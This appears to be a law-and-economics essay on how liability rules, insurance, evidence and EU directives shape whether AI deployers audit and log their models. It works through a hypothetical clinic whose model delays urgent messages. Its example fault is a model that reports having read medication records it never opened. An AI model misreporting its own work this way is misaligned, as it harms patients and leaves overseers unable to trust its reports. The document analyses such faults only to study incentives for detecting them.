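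For the clinic, the danger is a faulty model and the care is a repair. Suppose that every harmed patient sues and that courts make no mistakes. A court that judges the clinic only on what it actually knew will not blame it for failing to repair a fault it didn't know about, so the clinic pays nothing if it stays ignorant. An audit, with repair if needed, costs $100,000 on average, as before, so the clinic will choose not to audit.

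If the court treats failing to audit as negligent in itself, a clinic that doesn't audit owes damages whenever its model proves faulty. That happens 20% of the time and costs $1 million, so the clinic pays $200,000 on average, while auditing still costs $100,000. The $200,000 follows the economic models, in which a negligent firm pays for all the harm. A court applying ordinary rules of causation would exclude the tenth of the harm that no repair would have prevented, which gives the earlier figure of $180,000.

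Under strict liability, ignorance again costs $200,000. Auditing costs $120,000, because a clinic with a faulty model pays for the repair and compensates patients for the remaining $100,000 of harm.

| Rule | Average cost of staying ignorant | Average cost of auditing, with repair if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Court considers only what the clinic knew | $0 | $100,000 |
| Failing to audit is itself negligent | $200,000 | $100,000 |
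| Strict liability | $200,000 | $120,000 |

Whatever the rule, the total cost to the clinic and its patients is $200,000 without an audit and $120,000 with one. The rule determines only how much of that cost each bears. When a court considers only actual knowledge, the patients bear all $200,000 if the clinic doesn't audit the model, and the clinic would have to spend $100,000 to spare them most of it.

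Making audits cheaper would not solve this, because even a free audit might reveal a fault that the clinic would then have to repair, leaving it worse off by $40,000 on average. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, risk aversion aside, information makes a firm worse off under this rule if informed firms must spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones. An informed clinic must spend an average of 0.8 × $0 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000, while an uninformed clinic need not spend anything.

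The comparison reverses if the clinic has stronger grounds for suspicion. Once the chance of a fault exceeds about 22%, even an uninformed clinic should repair its model, because the expected harm prevented is greater than the $200,000 repair cost. If a warning from the developer raises the chance to 25%, a clinic that stays ignorant must pay $200,000 for a repair it may not need, while an audit followed by any necessary repair costs only $110,000 on average. Auditing is then cheaper even though the court still considers only what the clinic knew. Ignorance is therefore most profitable when suspicion is weak, and warnings from developers, regulators or other clinics can make it unprofitable.

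### Four versions of the negligence rule

Bajtelsmit and Thistle compare four negligence rules, which differ in how the court treats a firm that failed to inform itself.

Under complete negligence, a firm must inform itself as well as take care. A firm that does not inform itself is liable for any harm it causes, however careful it was otherwise. A clinic that repaired its model without auditing it would spend $200,000 and still owe $20,000 on average for the harm the repair could not prevent.

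Under unconditional negligence, courts consider only the firm's care, but they set the standard as if the firm had all the information, whether or not the information was worth its price. A clinic with a faulty model meets the standard only if it repaired the model, and it then owes nothing even if it never audited. A clinic that neither audited nor repaired owes $200,000 on average.

Under conditional negligence, the court holds the firm to the informed standard only if the information was worth obtaining. If it was not, the court asks what a sensible but uninformed firm would have done. Since the clinic's audit is worth its $60,000, the court would expect the clinic to act as if it had the results. If the same audit cost $500,000, the court would not expect this, and a clinic that skipped the audit would owe nothing.

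Under actual-information negligence (the first row of the table), the firm must take whatever care is reasonable given what it actually knew, regardless of whether it should have known more.

Constructive knowledge most closely resembles the conditional rule. A court that attributes to a deployer what reasonable care would have revealed asks whether the information was worth getting and, if so, what a deployer who had it would have done. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that under the conditional rule, unlike the other three, information never has negative private value, even when the firm can buy insurance. An actual-knowledge test works like the actual-information rule and can reward a clinic for not looking. The doctrine of constructive knowledge is therefore much of the reason negligence law encourages monitoring.

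These results assume that courts always discover what care the firm took and whether it informed itself. The clinic's advantage from auditing shrinks if patients cannot always prove their case. Bajtelsmit and Thistle acknowledge that legal errors are likely to make information less valuable to the firm.

### Can negligence reward too much checking?

Kaplow and Shavell's *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (1992) raises the opposite concern. It finds that firms buy the right amount of legal advice about their liability for future acts under strict liability but too much under negligence. Under negligence, a firm that learns what the law requires and complies avoids all liability, even for accidents that still happen. Avoiding liability benefits the firm but not society, because the victims bear the loss instead.

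Audits can have the same effect. After an audit and any repair, the clinic's patients still bear $20,000 of expected harm, so the clinic gains $20,000 more from auditing than society does. If the audit cost $150,000, it would not be worth doing for society, because its benefit after paying for any repair would be only $140,000. Under the complete or unconditional rule, the clinic would audit anyway, because auditing would cost it $190,000 on average and ignorance would cost it $200,000. A strictly liable clinic would not audit, because auditing would cost it $210,000 on average.

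This happens only in a narrow range, when an audit costs between $140,000 and $160,000. The conditional rule removes the problem because a court applying it would not require a $150,000 audit. The greater danger is that a clinic unsure of what courts expect will check more than it needs to, for example by paying for elaborate reports that add little to what a sample of 300 messages would show.

Kaplow and Shavell are more critical of advice that identifies mistakes the legal system is likely to make, concluding that firms buy too much of it under both negligence and strict liability. If a clinic pays a lawyer and learns that local courts never ask whether anyone read the logs, it might stop reading them, which would save it money but make its patients less safe.

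### Insurance

Few clinics would pay these damages themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that medical malpractice payouts typically stop at the limit of the doctor's insurance policy, and that doctors rarely pay out of pocket. Another study they cite found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of companies had to pay personally.

Insurance can make ignorance attractive even if the insurer sets a fair price and knows exactly how much care the clinic takes. An uninformed clinic can pay a fixed premium of $200,000 and face no further uncertainty. If failing to audit is negligent, a clinic that audits has an 80% chance of paying only $60,000, but a 20% chance of paying $260,000 for the audit and the repair. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this uncertainty classification risk, because the firm does not know which risk class an audit would put it in.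 A firm that dislikes this risk enough will prefer to stay uninformed. In this example, auditing costs $100,000 less on average, and its bad outcome costs only $60,000 more than the premium. Classification risk would therefore deter only a clinic that could afford a steady premium but might not survive a sudden repair bill.

A better insurance policy can remove the gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, under strict liability, an insurer could charge every firm the same premium and give a rebate to those that discover a danger and take the extra care it requires. The clinic's premium would be $60,000, with $40,000 for the average cost of repairs and $20,000 for the average cost of the remaining harm. Because the rebate would in effect pay for the repair, the clinic would pay $120,000, including the audit, whether or not its model was faulty.

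Insurers often cannot see how carefully a policyholder behaves. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compares insurers that can with insurers that cannot. If the insurer cannot tell whether the clinic audits, it must charge the same premium either way. Auditing then adds $100,000 to a fully insured clinic's costs and saves it nothing, so the clinic has no financial reason to audit. An insurer can respond by covering only part of any loss. With the clinic's figures, auditing becomes worthwhile only if the clinic pays more than half of the damages itself, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying insurance.

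Two features of real insurance weaken this effect. First, insurers commonly renew liability policies every year and can raise the premium after a bad claim. Second, insurance costs more than the expected claims. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, notes that this extra charge, called a loading, is often 30% to 40%. Firms therefore buy less insurance and keep more of the risk, which can restore some of their incentive to find faults.

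Negligence lawsuits may also help insurers learn what their policyholders do. Lando points out in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule* that under strict liability a victim may have no reason to report how the injurer behaved, because the victim wins regardless. Under negligence, the lawyer for a patient suing a clinic has to investigate whether the clinic audited its model, and the clinic's insurer can use the findings.

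Insurance contract law has its own version of constructive knowledge. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a business buying insurance must disclose the important facts it knows or ought to know, including what a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed. A clinic could therefore have trouble keeping its premium low by not reading its logs.

Insurance for AI failures is still developing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber, professional and general liability policies may cover AI losses without mentioning them, and that insurers have not priced the risk. A clinic with silent coverage is much like the fully insured clinic whose premium does not depend on auditing. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London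 insurance market, believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. They also recommend that insurers exclude some losses that many policyholders could suffer at once, such as those caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims. Such an exclusion might cover the fault that harms the clinic's patients, which would restore the clinic's reason to audit as long as it had enough money to lose. If its assets were worth only $400,000, it could lose no more than that, so ignorance would cost it at most $80,000 on average, less than the $100,000 cost of auditing. The patients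 would also go largely uncompensated.

Trout and colleagues would prefer explicit AI coverage with conditions attached. They urge insurers to ask about a system's safeguards, test its performance before selling a policy, and encourage or require regular testing afterwards. They also want insurers to factor test scores into prices and work with model suppliers to track policyholders' controls. After a major claim, the insurer could make a structured investigation of the failure a condition of payment. Each measure gives the insurer information it lacks in the fixed-premium model. These are still mostly proposals, and the lead author works for a company that specializes in AI insurance. But they make economic sense, because an insurer that could verify an audit could charge the clinic less for having done one.

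### Punitive damages

The calculations so far include only compensation. American courts can also award punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Ordinary carelessness usually doesn't justify them. In California, a plaintiff who relies on a defendant's disregard for safety must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the disregard was willful and conscious. A defendant can consciously disregard a danger only if it is aware of it, so the clinic that read its logs and did nothing faces the greatest risk of punitive damages.

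*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) is the best-known example. A boy suffered severe burns when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto ruptured in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the company had put off inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount. The crash tests, which Ford could have used to make the car safer, became central evidence that it had known of the danger.

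Punitive damages can discourage a clinic from auditing only if it might not repair every fault it finds. A manager may not read the auditor's report, or the clinic may have no money for a repair that year. Suppose that failing to audit is negligent, and that a clinic which finds a fault and ignores it must pay $1 million in compensation plus $3 million in punitive damages. If the clinic fails to act on 10% of the faults it finds, auditing costs $176,000 on average, still less than the $200,000 cost of ignorance. If it fails to act on more than about 13%, ignorance is cheaper. Without punitive damages, that threshold would be about 63%. A disorganized clinic therefore has a reason not to audit until it has a reliable procedure for acting on what it finds.

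For punitive damages against a company, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing, approved it or knew of it. This protects companies from punishment for what a junior employee concealed, but it may also tempt senior managers to keep audit reports from reaching them. Insurance increases the temptation. A clinic's insurer can cover harm the clinic caused through ignorance, but California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so the clinic must pay any damages of that kind for ignoring what it learned.

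Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court described willful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who had received several complaints about invented checks and then canceled the audit might fit that description. A clinic that thinks its model has a 20% chance of being faulty and never arranges an audit probably does not. Punitive damages therefore do little to discourage ordinary failures to look. They matter less in England, where courts award them only in narrow categories of cases.

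### When monitoring itself created liability

In all these cases, the clinic owes its patients a duty of care whether or not it monitors its model. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), by contrast, monitoring changed which legal rule applied. Prodigy ran an early online service with message boards. An anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for defamation.

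Defamation law held publishers such as newspapers responsible for what they printed, but distributors such as booksellers were liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court treated an online service that did not review its content as a distributor, and the service won. Prodigy, another online service, advertised itself as family-oriented. It had rules about what users could post, software that screened for offensive language, and volunteers who could remove messages. Four years after *Cubby*, a New York court held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, even though users posted about 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. A service was therefore much safer checking no messages than checking some and risking liability for all of them.

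Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplies and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. One aim, according to the accompanying congressional report, was to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection from publisher liability applies even after a service has received a complaint. The court reasoned that if notice led to liability, services would have less reason to investigate or screen messages, because doing so would give them notice more often.

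Section 230 removed the penalty for monitoring by protecting services whether or not they monitor. Prodigy could now safely remove harmful messages, but a competitor could just as safely ignore them. If lawmakers gave AI deployers the same immunity, the clinic would owe nothing whether it audited or not, and would save $100,000 by not auditing. Section 230 itself is unlikely to protect the clinic, since the patient's complaint concerns how the clinic handled an urgent message, not something a third party published. If protection instead depended on the clinic auditing its model and repairing the faults it found, the clinic would no longer have to fear auditing and would still have a reason to do it.

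## Logs as evidence for and against the firm that keeps them

The clinic's figures so far are based on the assumption that every harmed patient sues and can prove the case. Many patients cannot, so a cautious lawyer could argue against keeping logs at all. A patient who sues can force the clinic to hand over any logs it has, but without logs will struggle to prove that the clinic was at fault. Courts will not hold the absence of logs against the clinic, since it cannot hand over something that never existed. If all of this is true, a clinic that cares only about its own costs should not log what its model does.

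### The tracing probability

The value of this advice to the clinic depends on the tracing probability, which is the chance that someone notices a harm, links it to the model and proves the case against the clinic. Call it q. If failing to audit is negligent, a clinic that stays ignorant expects to pay $200,000 × q. Auditing, with a repair if needed, still costs $100,000 on average, and a clinic that audits owes nothing for the harm that remains. Auditing is cheaper only if

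$200,000 × q > $100,000,

which means that q must exceed one half. If the court excluded harm that no repair would have prevented, the $200,000 would become $180,000 and the threshold would rise to about 0.56.

Suppose that three in four harmed patients learn that the model mishandled their message. If the clinic kept no logs, perhaps only two in five of them can prove their case, so q is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Not auditing then costs the clinic $60,000, which is $40,000 less than auditing. But suppose the court presumes that a clinic without logs was at fault, and the clinic rebuts that presumption in only one case in fifteen. Then q rises to 0.7 and not auditing costs $140,000, which is $40,000 more than auditing.

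A clinic could also pay $30,000 for logging and never read the logs. If four in five of the informed patients could prove their case with those logs, q would be 0.6.

| What the clinic does | Tracing probability | Average cost to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no logs, and the court draws no conclusion from that | 0.3 | $60,000 |
| Keeps no logs, and the court presumes fault | 0.7 | $140,000 |
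| Keeps logs but never reads them | 0.6 | $150,000 |
| Audits its logs and repairs a faulty model | Any | $100,000 |

Keeping logs without reading them costs the clinic the most, because it pays for evidence against itself and gets no chance to prevent the harm. Once it has logs, it saves money by reading them. Whether it benefits from keeping logs at all depends on how courts treat a clinic that has none.

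Rules of evidence help only patients who know that the model may have contributed to their harm. If fewer than half of the harmed patients ever learned of the model's part, q would stay below one half even if all who learned of it won, and no presumption could make auditing worth its cost. Raising damages could make auditing worthwhile even then. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might make AI developers pay more than compensation if they did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose a harm. If a similar rule doubled the clinic's damages, staying ignorant would cost it $120,000 even at a tracing probability of 0.3.

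### Must the clinic hand over its logs?

Discovery lets American litigants demand relevant documents from each other before trial, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case. The log of how the model handled the patient's message is plainly relevant. So is a sample of other patients' messages, because it could reveal a recurring fault, although a court may have the clinic remove the names. The clinic benefits from the fact that discovery normally begins only after the patient has filed a lawsuit. A judge will dismiss a complaint that states too few facts, so a patient who does not suspect the model cannot use discovery to find out whether it was at fault.

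Privilege, which keeps some documents out of legal proceedings, gives the clinic little protection here. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) describe how the two main American rules apply in cases about stolen data. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with a technical consultant who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product immunity covers documents that a lawyer or consultant prepared because litigation was reasonably likely. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, and plaintiffs can generally obtain a company's event logs.

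Routine audits are also hard to shield from disclosure. The American health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a data breach in 2015 and tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court considered the audits normal business functions and did not accept that putting lawyers in charge of them made them privileged. In a case against the restaurant chain Arby's, another court did protect the communications of a consultant whose only task was to help a lawyer assess whether the company complied with payment-card security rules. An audit meant to find and repair faults in a model looks much more like Premera's. The cautious lawyer is therefore largely right that the clinic would have to hand over its logs, and it would likely have to hand over its ordinary audit reports too.

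### Why lawyers discouraged written reports

Reports written after an incident are harder to classify, because companies want them both for legal advice and for repairs. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the bank hired a law firm the next day, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report described which defenses had failed and what the bank should change. Mandiant sent it first to the law firm, which passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

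In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had not shown that the report would have been different if it had not expected a lawsuit. The court also noted that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with managers and technical staff.

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how such rulings affect security by conducting 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that investigators wrote reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in a quarter or fewer afterwards. An investigator said lawyers requested a formal report in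 less than 5% of cases.

Lawyers were especially reluctant to have a report written when the company's security had been poor, so companies kept the fewest records of the failures they could learn the most from. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. One worried about a client that receives nine written recommendations, adopts three, and then suffers an attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Many lawyers thought advising the client orally was enough. Investigators disagreed because the people who heard the advice might leave, and technical staff who wanted money for better defenses would have no document to show their managers.

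The researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common each practice is or prove what caused it. They also did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches. But the evidence that lawyers discouraged reports to keep them from plaintiffs is strong, because many of the lawyers described doing so.

The effect on routine audits seems to have been weaker. Some lawyers softened negative assessments, and one asked a security firm to leave a damning report as a draft. But most interviewees thought fear of discovery was more a theoretical than a real obstacle to testing security in advance, because the benefits far outweighed the legal risk.

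### Would AI deployers do the same?

The finding that fear of litigation does not deter routine security tests applies best to deployers whose models could harm the deployer itself, for example by deleting its files or paying false invoices. A company that tests its defenses is protecting itself, since a cyberattack can halt its business. The clinic's audit resembles such a test more than an investigation after a breach, but the clinic's faulty model mostly injures patients. If the clinic gains little from finding the fault beyond avoiding liability, the legal risk of a written audit weighs more heavily in its decision.

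After a patient is injured, the clinic's position is closer to Capital One's. It wants to know what the model did, it expects a lawsuit, and it may hire outside experts through its lawyers. It will probably get the same advice, to keep the logs but not write down what they mean. That advice would protect an AI deployer less than it protects a hacked company, because reconstructing an intrusion from network records takes specialists, whereas a patient's expert can compare the checks the model reported with the files it opened. The lack of a written report would still make it harder for the clinic's staff to repair the model and for other clinics to learn of the fault. Some insurers may object if they follow Trout and colleagues' recommendation to ask for a structured investigation before settling a major claim.

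Schwarcz and colleagues propose confidentiality for the materials produced while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and findings. A similar rule could keep the clinic's internal discussion of the fault private while giving patients the logs and a factual account of what the model did.

### Can a patient win without logs?

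A patient can prove that a clinic without logs was careless more easily than a cautious lawyer might assume. Employees can testify that nobody reviewed the model's work, and the absence of logs supports their testimony. Ramakrishnan notes that a court can judge negligence without understanding a model's inner workings, just as it can judge human error without understanding the brain. In cases about careless supervision, for instance, courts look at accident rates and the quality of training. But causation is harder to prove without logs that show what an audit would have found.

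Other records may fill part of the gap. The medical-records system lists which files were opened, which can show that the model didn't make a check it reported. The developer may also have a copy of the exchange. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, while victims will find it harder to link a harm to a model that anyone can download. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to make models downloadable, which is the riskier form of release. A clinic gains in the same way by running a downloaded model on its own computers. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a firm must weigh this advantage against the risk that a court will find the less traceable choice careless in itself.

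American courts sometimes require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. So few people had taken that much that no study could show whether the overdose caused the disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the act caused it. Failing to review a model is careless because it makes delays to urgent messages more likely, so a patient whose urgent message was delayed could use the same argument. Ramakrishnan thinks Calabresi's version may be especially generous to plaintiffs but finds similar leniency throughout negligence law.

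The malfunction can itself be evidence of carelessness. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adapt this rule to AI, so that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned can reach the jury without other evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the defendant to prove that it was careful. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. Inventing medication checks might violate such an expectation.

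If plaintiffs no longer had to prove carelessness, they might stop investigating it, and the public would learn less about how firms manage AI. Ramakrishnan replies that plaintiffs would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing because it can bring higher damages. Early lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests.

The proposal concerns developers and fits deployers less well. When a model invents checks, a court can reasonably suspect that someone built or tested it badly. The court has less reason to suspect the clinic, since even a careful clinic may receive some invented checks before its first audit. Suspecting the clinic becomes more reasonable the longer the fault lasts. If the model invented checks in one message in a hundred for a year, a reasonable audit would very probably have caught it. But to show how long the fault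 lasted, the patient again needs logs or a substitute for them.

### When a missing record counts against the defendant

Destroying logs is riskier than never making them. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so a clinic has to stop any automatic deletion once a patient threatens to sue. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records are lost because a party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it, such as letting the jury hear about the missing records. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavorable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A clinic that routinely deletes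 its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, usually doesn't violate any duty to preserve evidence.

Rule 37(e) does not cover records that nobody made, but courts sometimes help the injured person if the defendant had a duty to make them. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a Florida hospital could not produce the surgeon's notes of an operation. The state's supreme court held that if missing records prevent a patient from making out a case, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent. In the English case *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman had lost some of his hearing, and the shipping company he worked for had never measured the noise he was exposed to. The Court of Appeal said that judges should view the worker's evidence benevolently and the company's critically, because the company had breached its duty to measure the noise.

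In both cases the duty to make the record was well established. The duty to log an AI model is less settled, although some AI laws require certain deployers to keep logs for a set period. A patient could argue that reasonable care requires logging, because nobody can audit a model that leaves no record. If a court agreed, the lack of logs would itself be a breach, and the court might also presume fault, as in *Valcin*. The claim that courts will ignore missing logs is therefore the weakest part of the case against logging. A clinic that relies on it assumes a tracing probability of 0.3 when the true figure may be 0.7.

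### The revised Product Liability Directive

EU law is about to make some of these presumptions explicit, though mainly for manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. They cannot claim for purely financial loss.

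Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853*, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The directive's explanatory recitals add that the defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds, although legal privilege still applies. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not comply with mandatory safety rules. According to the recitals, a product without the logging functions that the law requires does not comply, so a manufacturer cannot benefit from leaving them out.

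Courts will also presume causation if the defect typically causes that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Most deployers fall outside the Directive, which covers manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. A clinic counts as a manufacturer if it develops a model for its own use, presents someone else's model as its own, or substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Otherwise the patient can sue the developer under the Directive but would need to use national negligence law to sue the clinic. The Directive leaves it to national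 law whether a patient suing the developer can obtain evidence from third parties, such as the clinic that holds the logs.

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a model supplied earlier stays under the old rules. A software update could bring an older model under the new rules, however, because the recitals treat a substantial modification as a new release. A directive creates duties between private parties only through national legislation, which not every country has ready. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

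### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Another proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have applied directly to deployers in claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the deployer of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts emergency patients, to preserve and disclose evidence about that system. If the deployer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

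The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. A patient would have had to show that the deployer was at fault, for instance because it had not monitored the system as the developer's instructions required, and that the system's output caused the injury. If the deployer's fault was reasonably likely to have influenced that output, the court would then have presumed that it did, unless the deployer proved otherwise.

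This would have helped the clinic's patient with the hardest part of the case, showing that an audit would have made a difference. The disclosure order covered only evidence the deployer had, so it would have helped less against a clinic that had never logged anything. The proposal would also have given deployers of high-risk systems an incentive to keep good records, because they could have avoided the presumption about causation by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

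In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who sue deployers therefore still depend on each country's own rules about fault and evidence. Interest in EU-wide rules revived in 2026 after several incidents involving AI agents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

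### What logs can prove in the clinic's favor

Logs can also help the clinic in court, but the case against logging includes only the lawsuits in which they hurt it. Logs can show that the model marked a message as urgent within seconds and that the patient's treatment was late for some other reason, such as a missed phone call. They also help the clinic prove that it reviewed its model. The $100,000 figure for the cost of auditing holds only if a court accepts that the clinic took reasonable care, and the clinic would have trouble proving that without records.

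These benefits could outweigh what the clinic saves by not auditing, which is $40,000 a year at a tracing probability of 0.3. Auditing would be cheaper if the logs defeated one unfounded $50,000 claim a year that the clinic would otherwise have lost or settled. A clinic that patients rarely sue would gain less.

Logs can also shift blame to the developer. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for dividing fault among developers, companies that adapt a model, deployers and users. Courts would examine the AI system's behavior, including its goals, how it predicted consequences and its safeguards, and would map how each person and system contributed to the harm. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful, so a court would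 have to examine what happened afterwards to decide who was at fault.

The clinic's log might show that the clinic gave the model clear instructions and access to the patient's medication record, and that the model reported having read the record when it had not opened it. The clinic could then argue that the fault lay in the model and not in how its staff had set it up. But the patient's lawyer could use the same log to count how many times the model had done this before and ask why nobody at the clinic had noticed.

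## How liability treats a firm that finds its own failures

A clinic that audits its model may give a patient's lawyer better evidence, even if it then repairs the model. Under a negligence rule, that evidence costs the clinic little, because it took reasonable care and owes nothing for the injuries that remain. Under strict liability, the clinic must pay for those injuries, so it can lose money if the audit makes them easier to trace.

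*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines how liability affects a firm's willingness to look for wrongdoing. It covers companies that must pay for their employees' crimes and deliberate wrongs, such as a brokerage whose brokers defraud customers.

### Preventing and policing

Preventive measures, in Arlen and Kraakman's terms, make misconduct harder or less profitable without changing the chance of detection. A drug company might improve warehouse security or stop tying bonuses to short-term profits. Policing measures raise the chance of detection. They include recording brokers' calls, investigating suspicions and reporting wrongdoers to the authorities.

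Strict liability works well for prevention. If the penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, the firm pays for the full harm on average and gains from every preventive measure that is worth its cost. The court doesn't need to identify those measures, which is an advantage because a judge would struggle to tell a bonus plan that rewards good work from one that rewards fraud.

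Monitoring employees has two opposite effects on a strictly liable firm's expected penalties. It lowers them by deterring some wrongs, but raises them by exposing more of the wrongs that still occur. Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor them, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If F is the penalty for each detected wrong, monitoring raises the firm's expected penalties from 5 × 1/5 × F = F to 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, and the firm must also pay for the monitoring. Raising F will not induce this firm to monitor, because the 0.5F that monitoring adds to its expected penalties grows with F.

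Strict liability can encourage too little monitoring even when monitoring reduces a firm's expected penalties. Suppose monitoring reduces them from F to two-thirds of F, where F is the penalty for each detected wrong. It prevents three wrongs and leaves two, each with a 1/3 chance of detection. Monitoring is therefore worth 3h to society, where h is the harm from each wrong. A penalty of 3h would make the firm bear the full harm of the remaining wrongs, but monitoring would then save the firm only h. For monitoring to be worth as much to the firm as to society, the penalty would have to be 9h, which would cause the firm to spend too much on prevention and do too little business.

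Duty-based liability, such as negligence, avoids this conflict because a firm that monitors as the law requires owes nothing for the wrongs it exposes. Its drawback, which Shavell identified, is that a careful firm does too much of the risky activity. After an audit, the clinic's patients still bear $20,000 of expected harm each year, or 20 cents per message. If the model saves the clinic 10 cents per message compared with having a nurse sort them, a clinic facing only negligence liability will use it, even though its patients lose twice what it saves.

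### The clinic under strict liability

Suppose that auditing makes all the remaining harm traceable, for instance because the clinic tells its patients what it found. A strictly liable clinic that does not audit expects to pay $200,000 × q, where q is the tracing probability. Auditing, with a repair if needed, costs $100,000 on average, and compensation for the remaining harm adds $20,000. The clinic will therefore audit only if

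$200,000 × q > $120,000,

which means that q must exceed 0.6. Under negligence, q needs to exceed only 0.5.

Exposure explains less than half of this difference. If auditing left the tracing probability unchanged, a strictly liable clinic would still have to pay for some of the remaining harm, and would audit only if q exceeded about 0.56. Exposure raises that threshold only to 0.6 because a repair prevents 90% of the harm and leaves little to expose. The effect is larger when a repair is less effective. If a repair prevents 60% of the harm, an audit is still worth its cost to society, but a strictly liable clinic will pay for one only if q exceeds 0.9.

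| Rule | Tracing probability needed if repair prevents 90% of the harm | If repair prevents 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strict liability, if auditing does not affect tracing | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Strict liability, if auditing makes remaining harm traceable | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the court excludes harm that no repair would have prevented, the negligence thresholds rise to 0.56 and 0.83, and negligence keeps only a small advantage. Arlen and Kraakman's concern therefore matters most for faults that a deployer can find but only partly fix.

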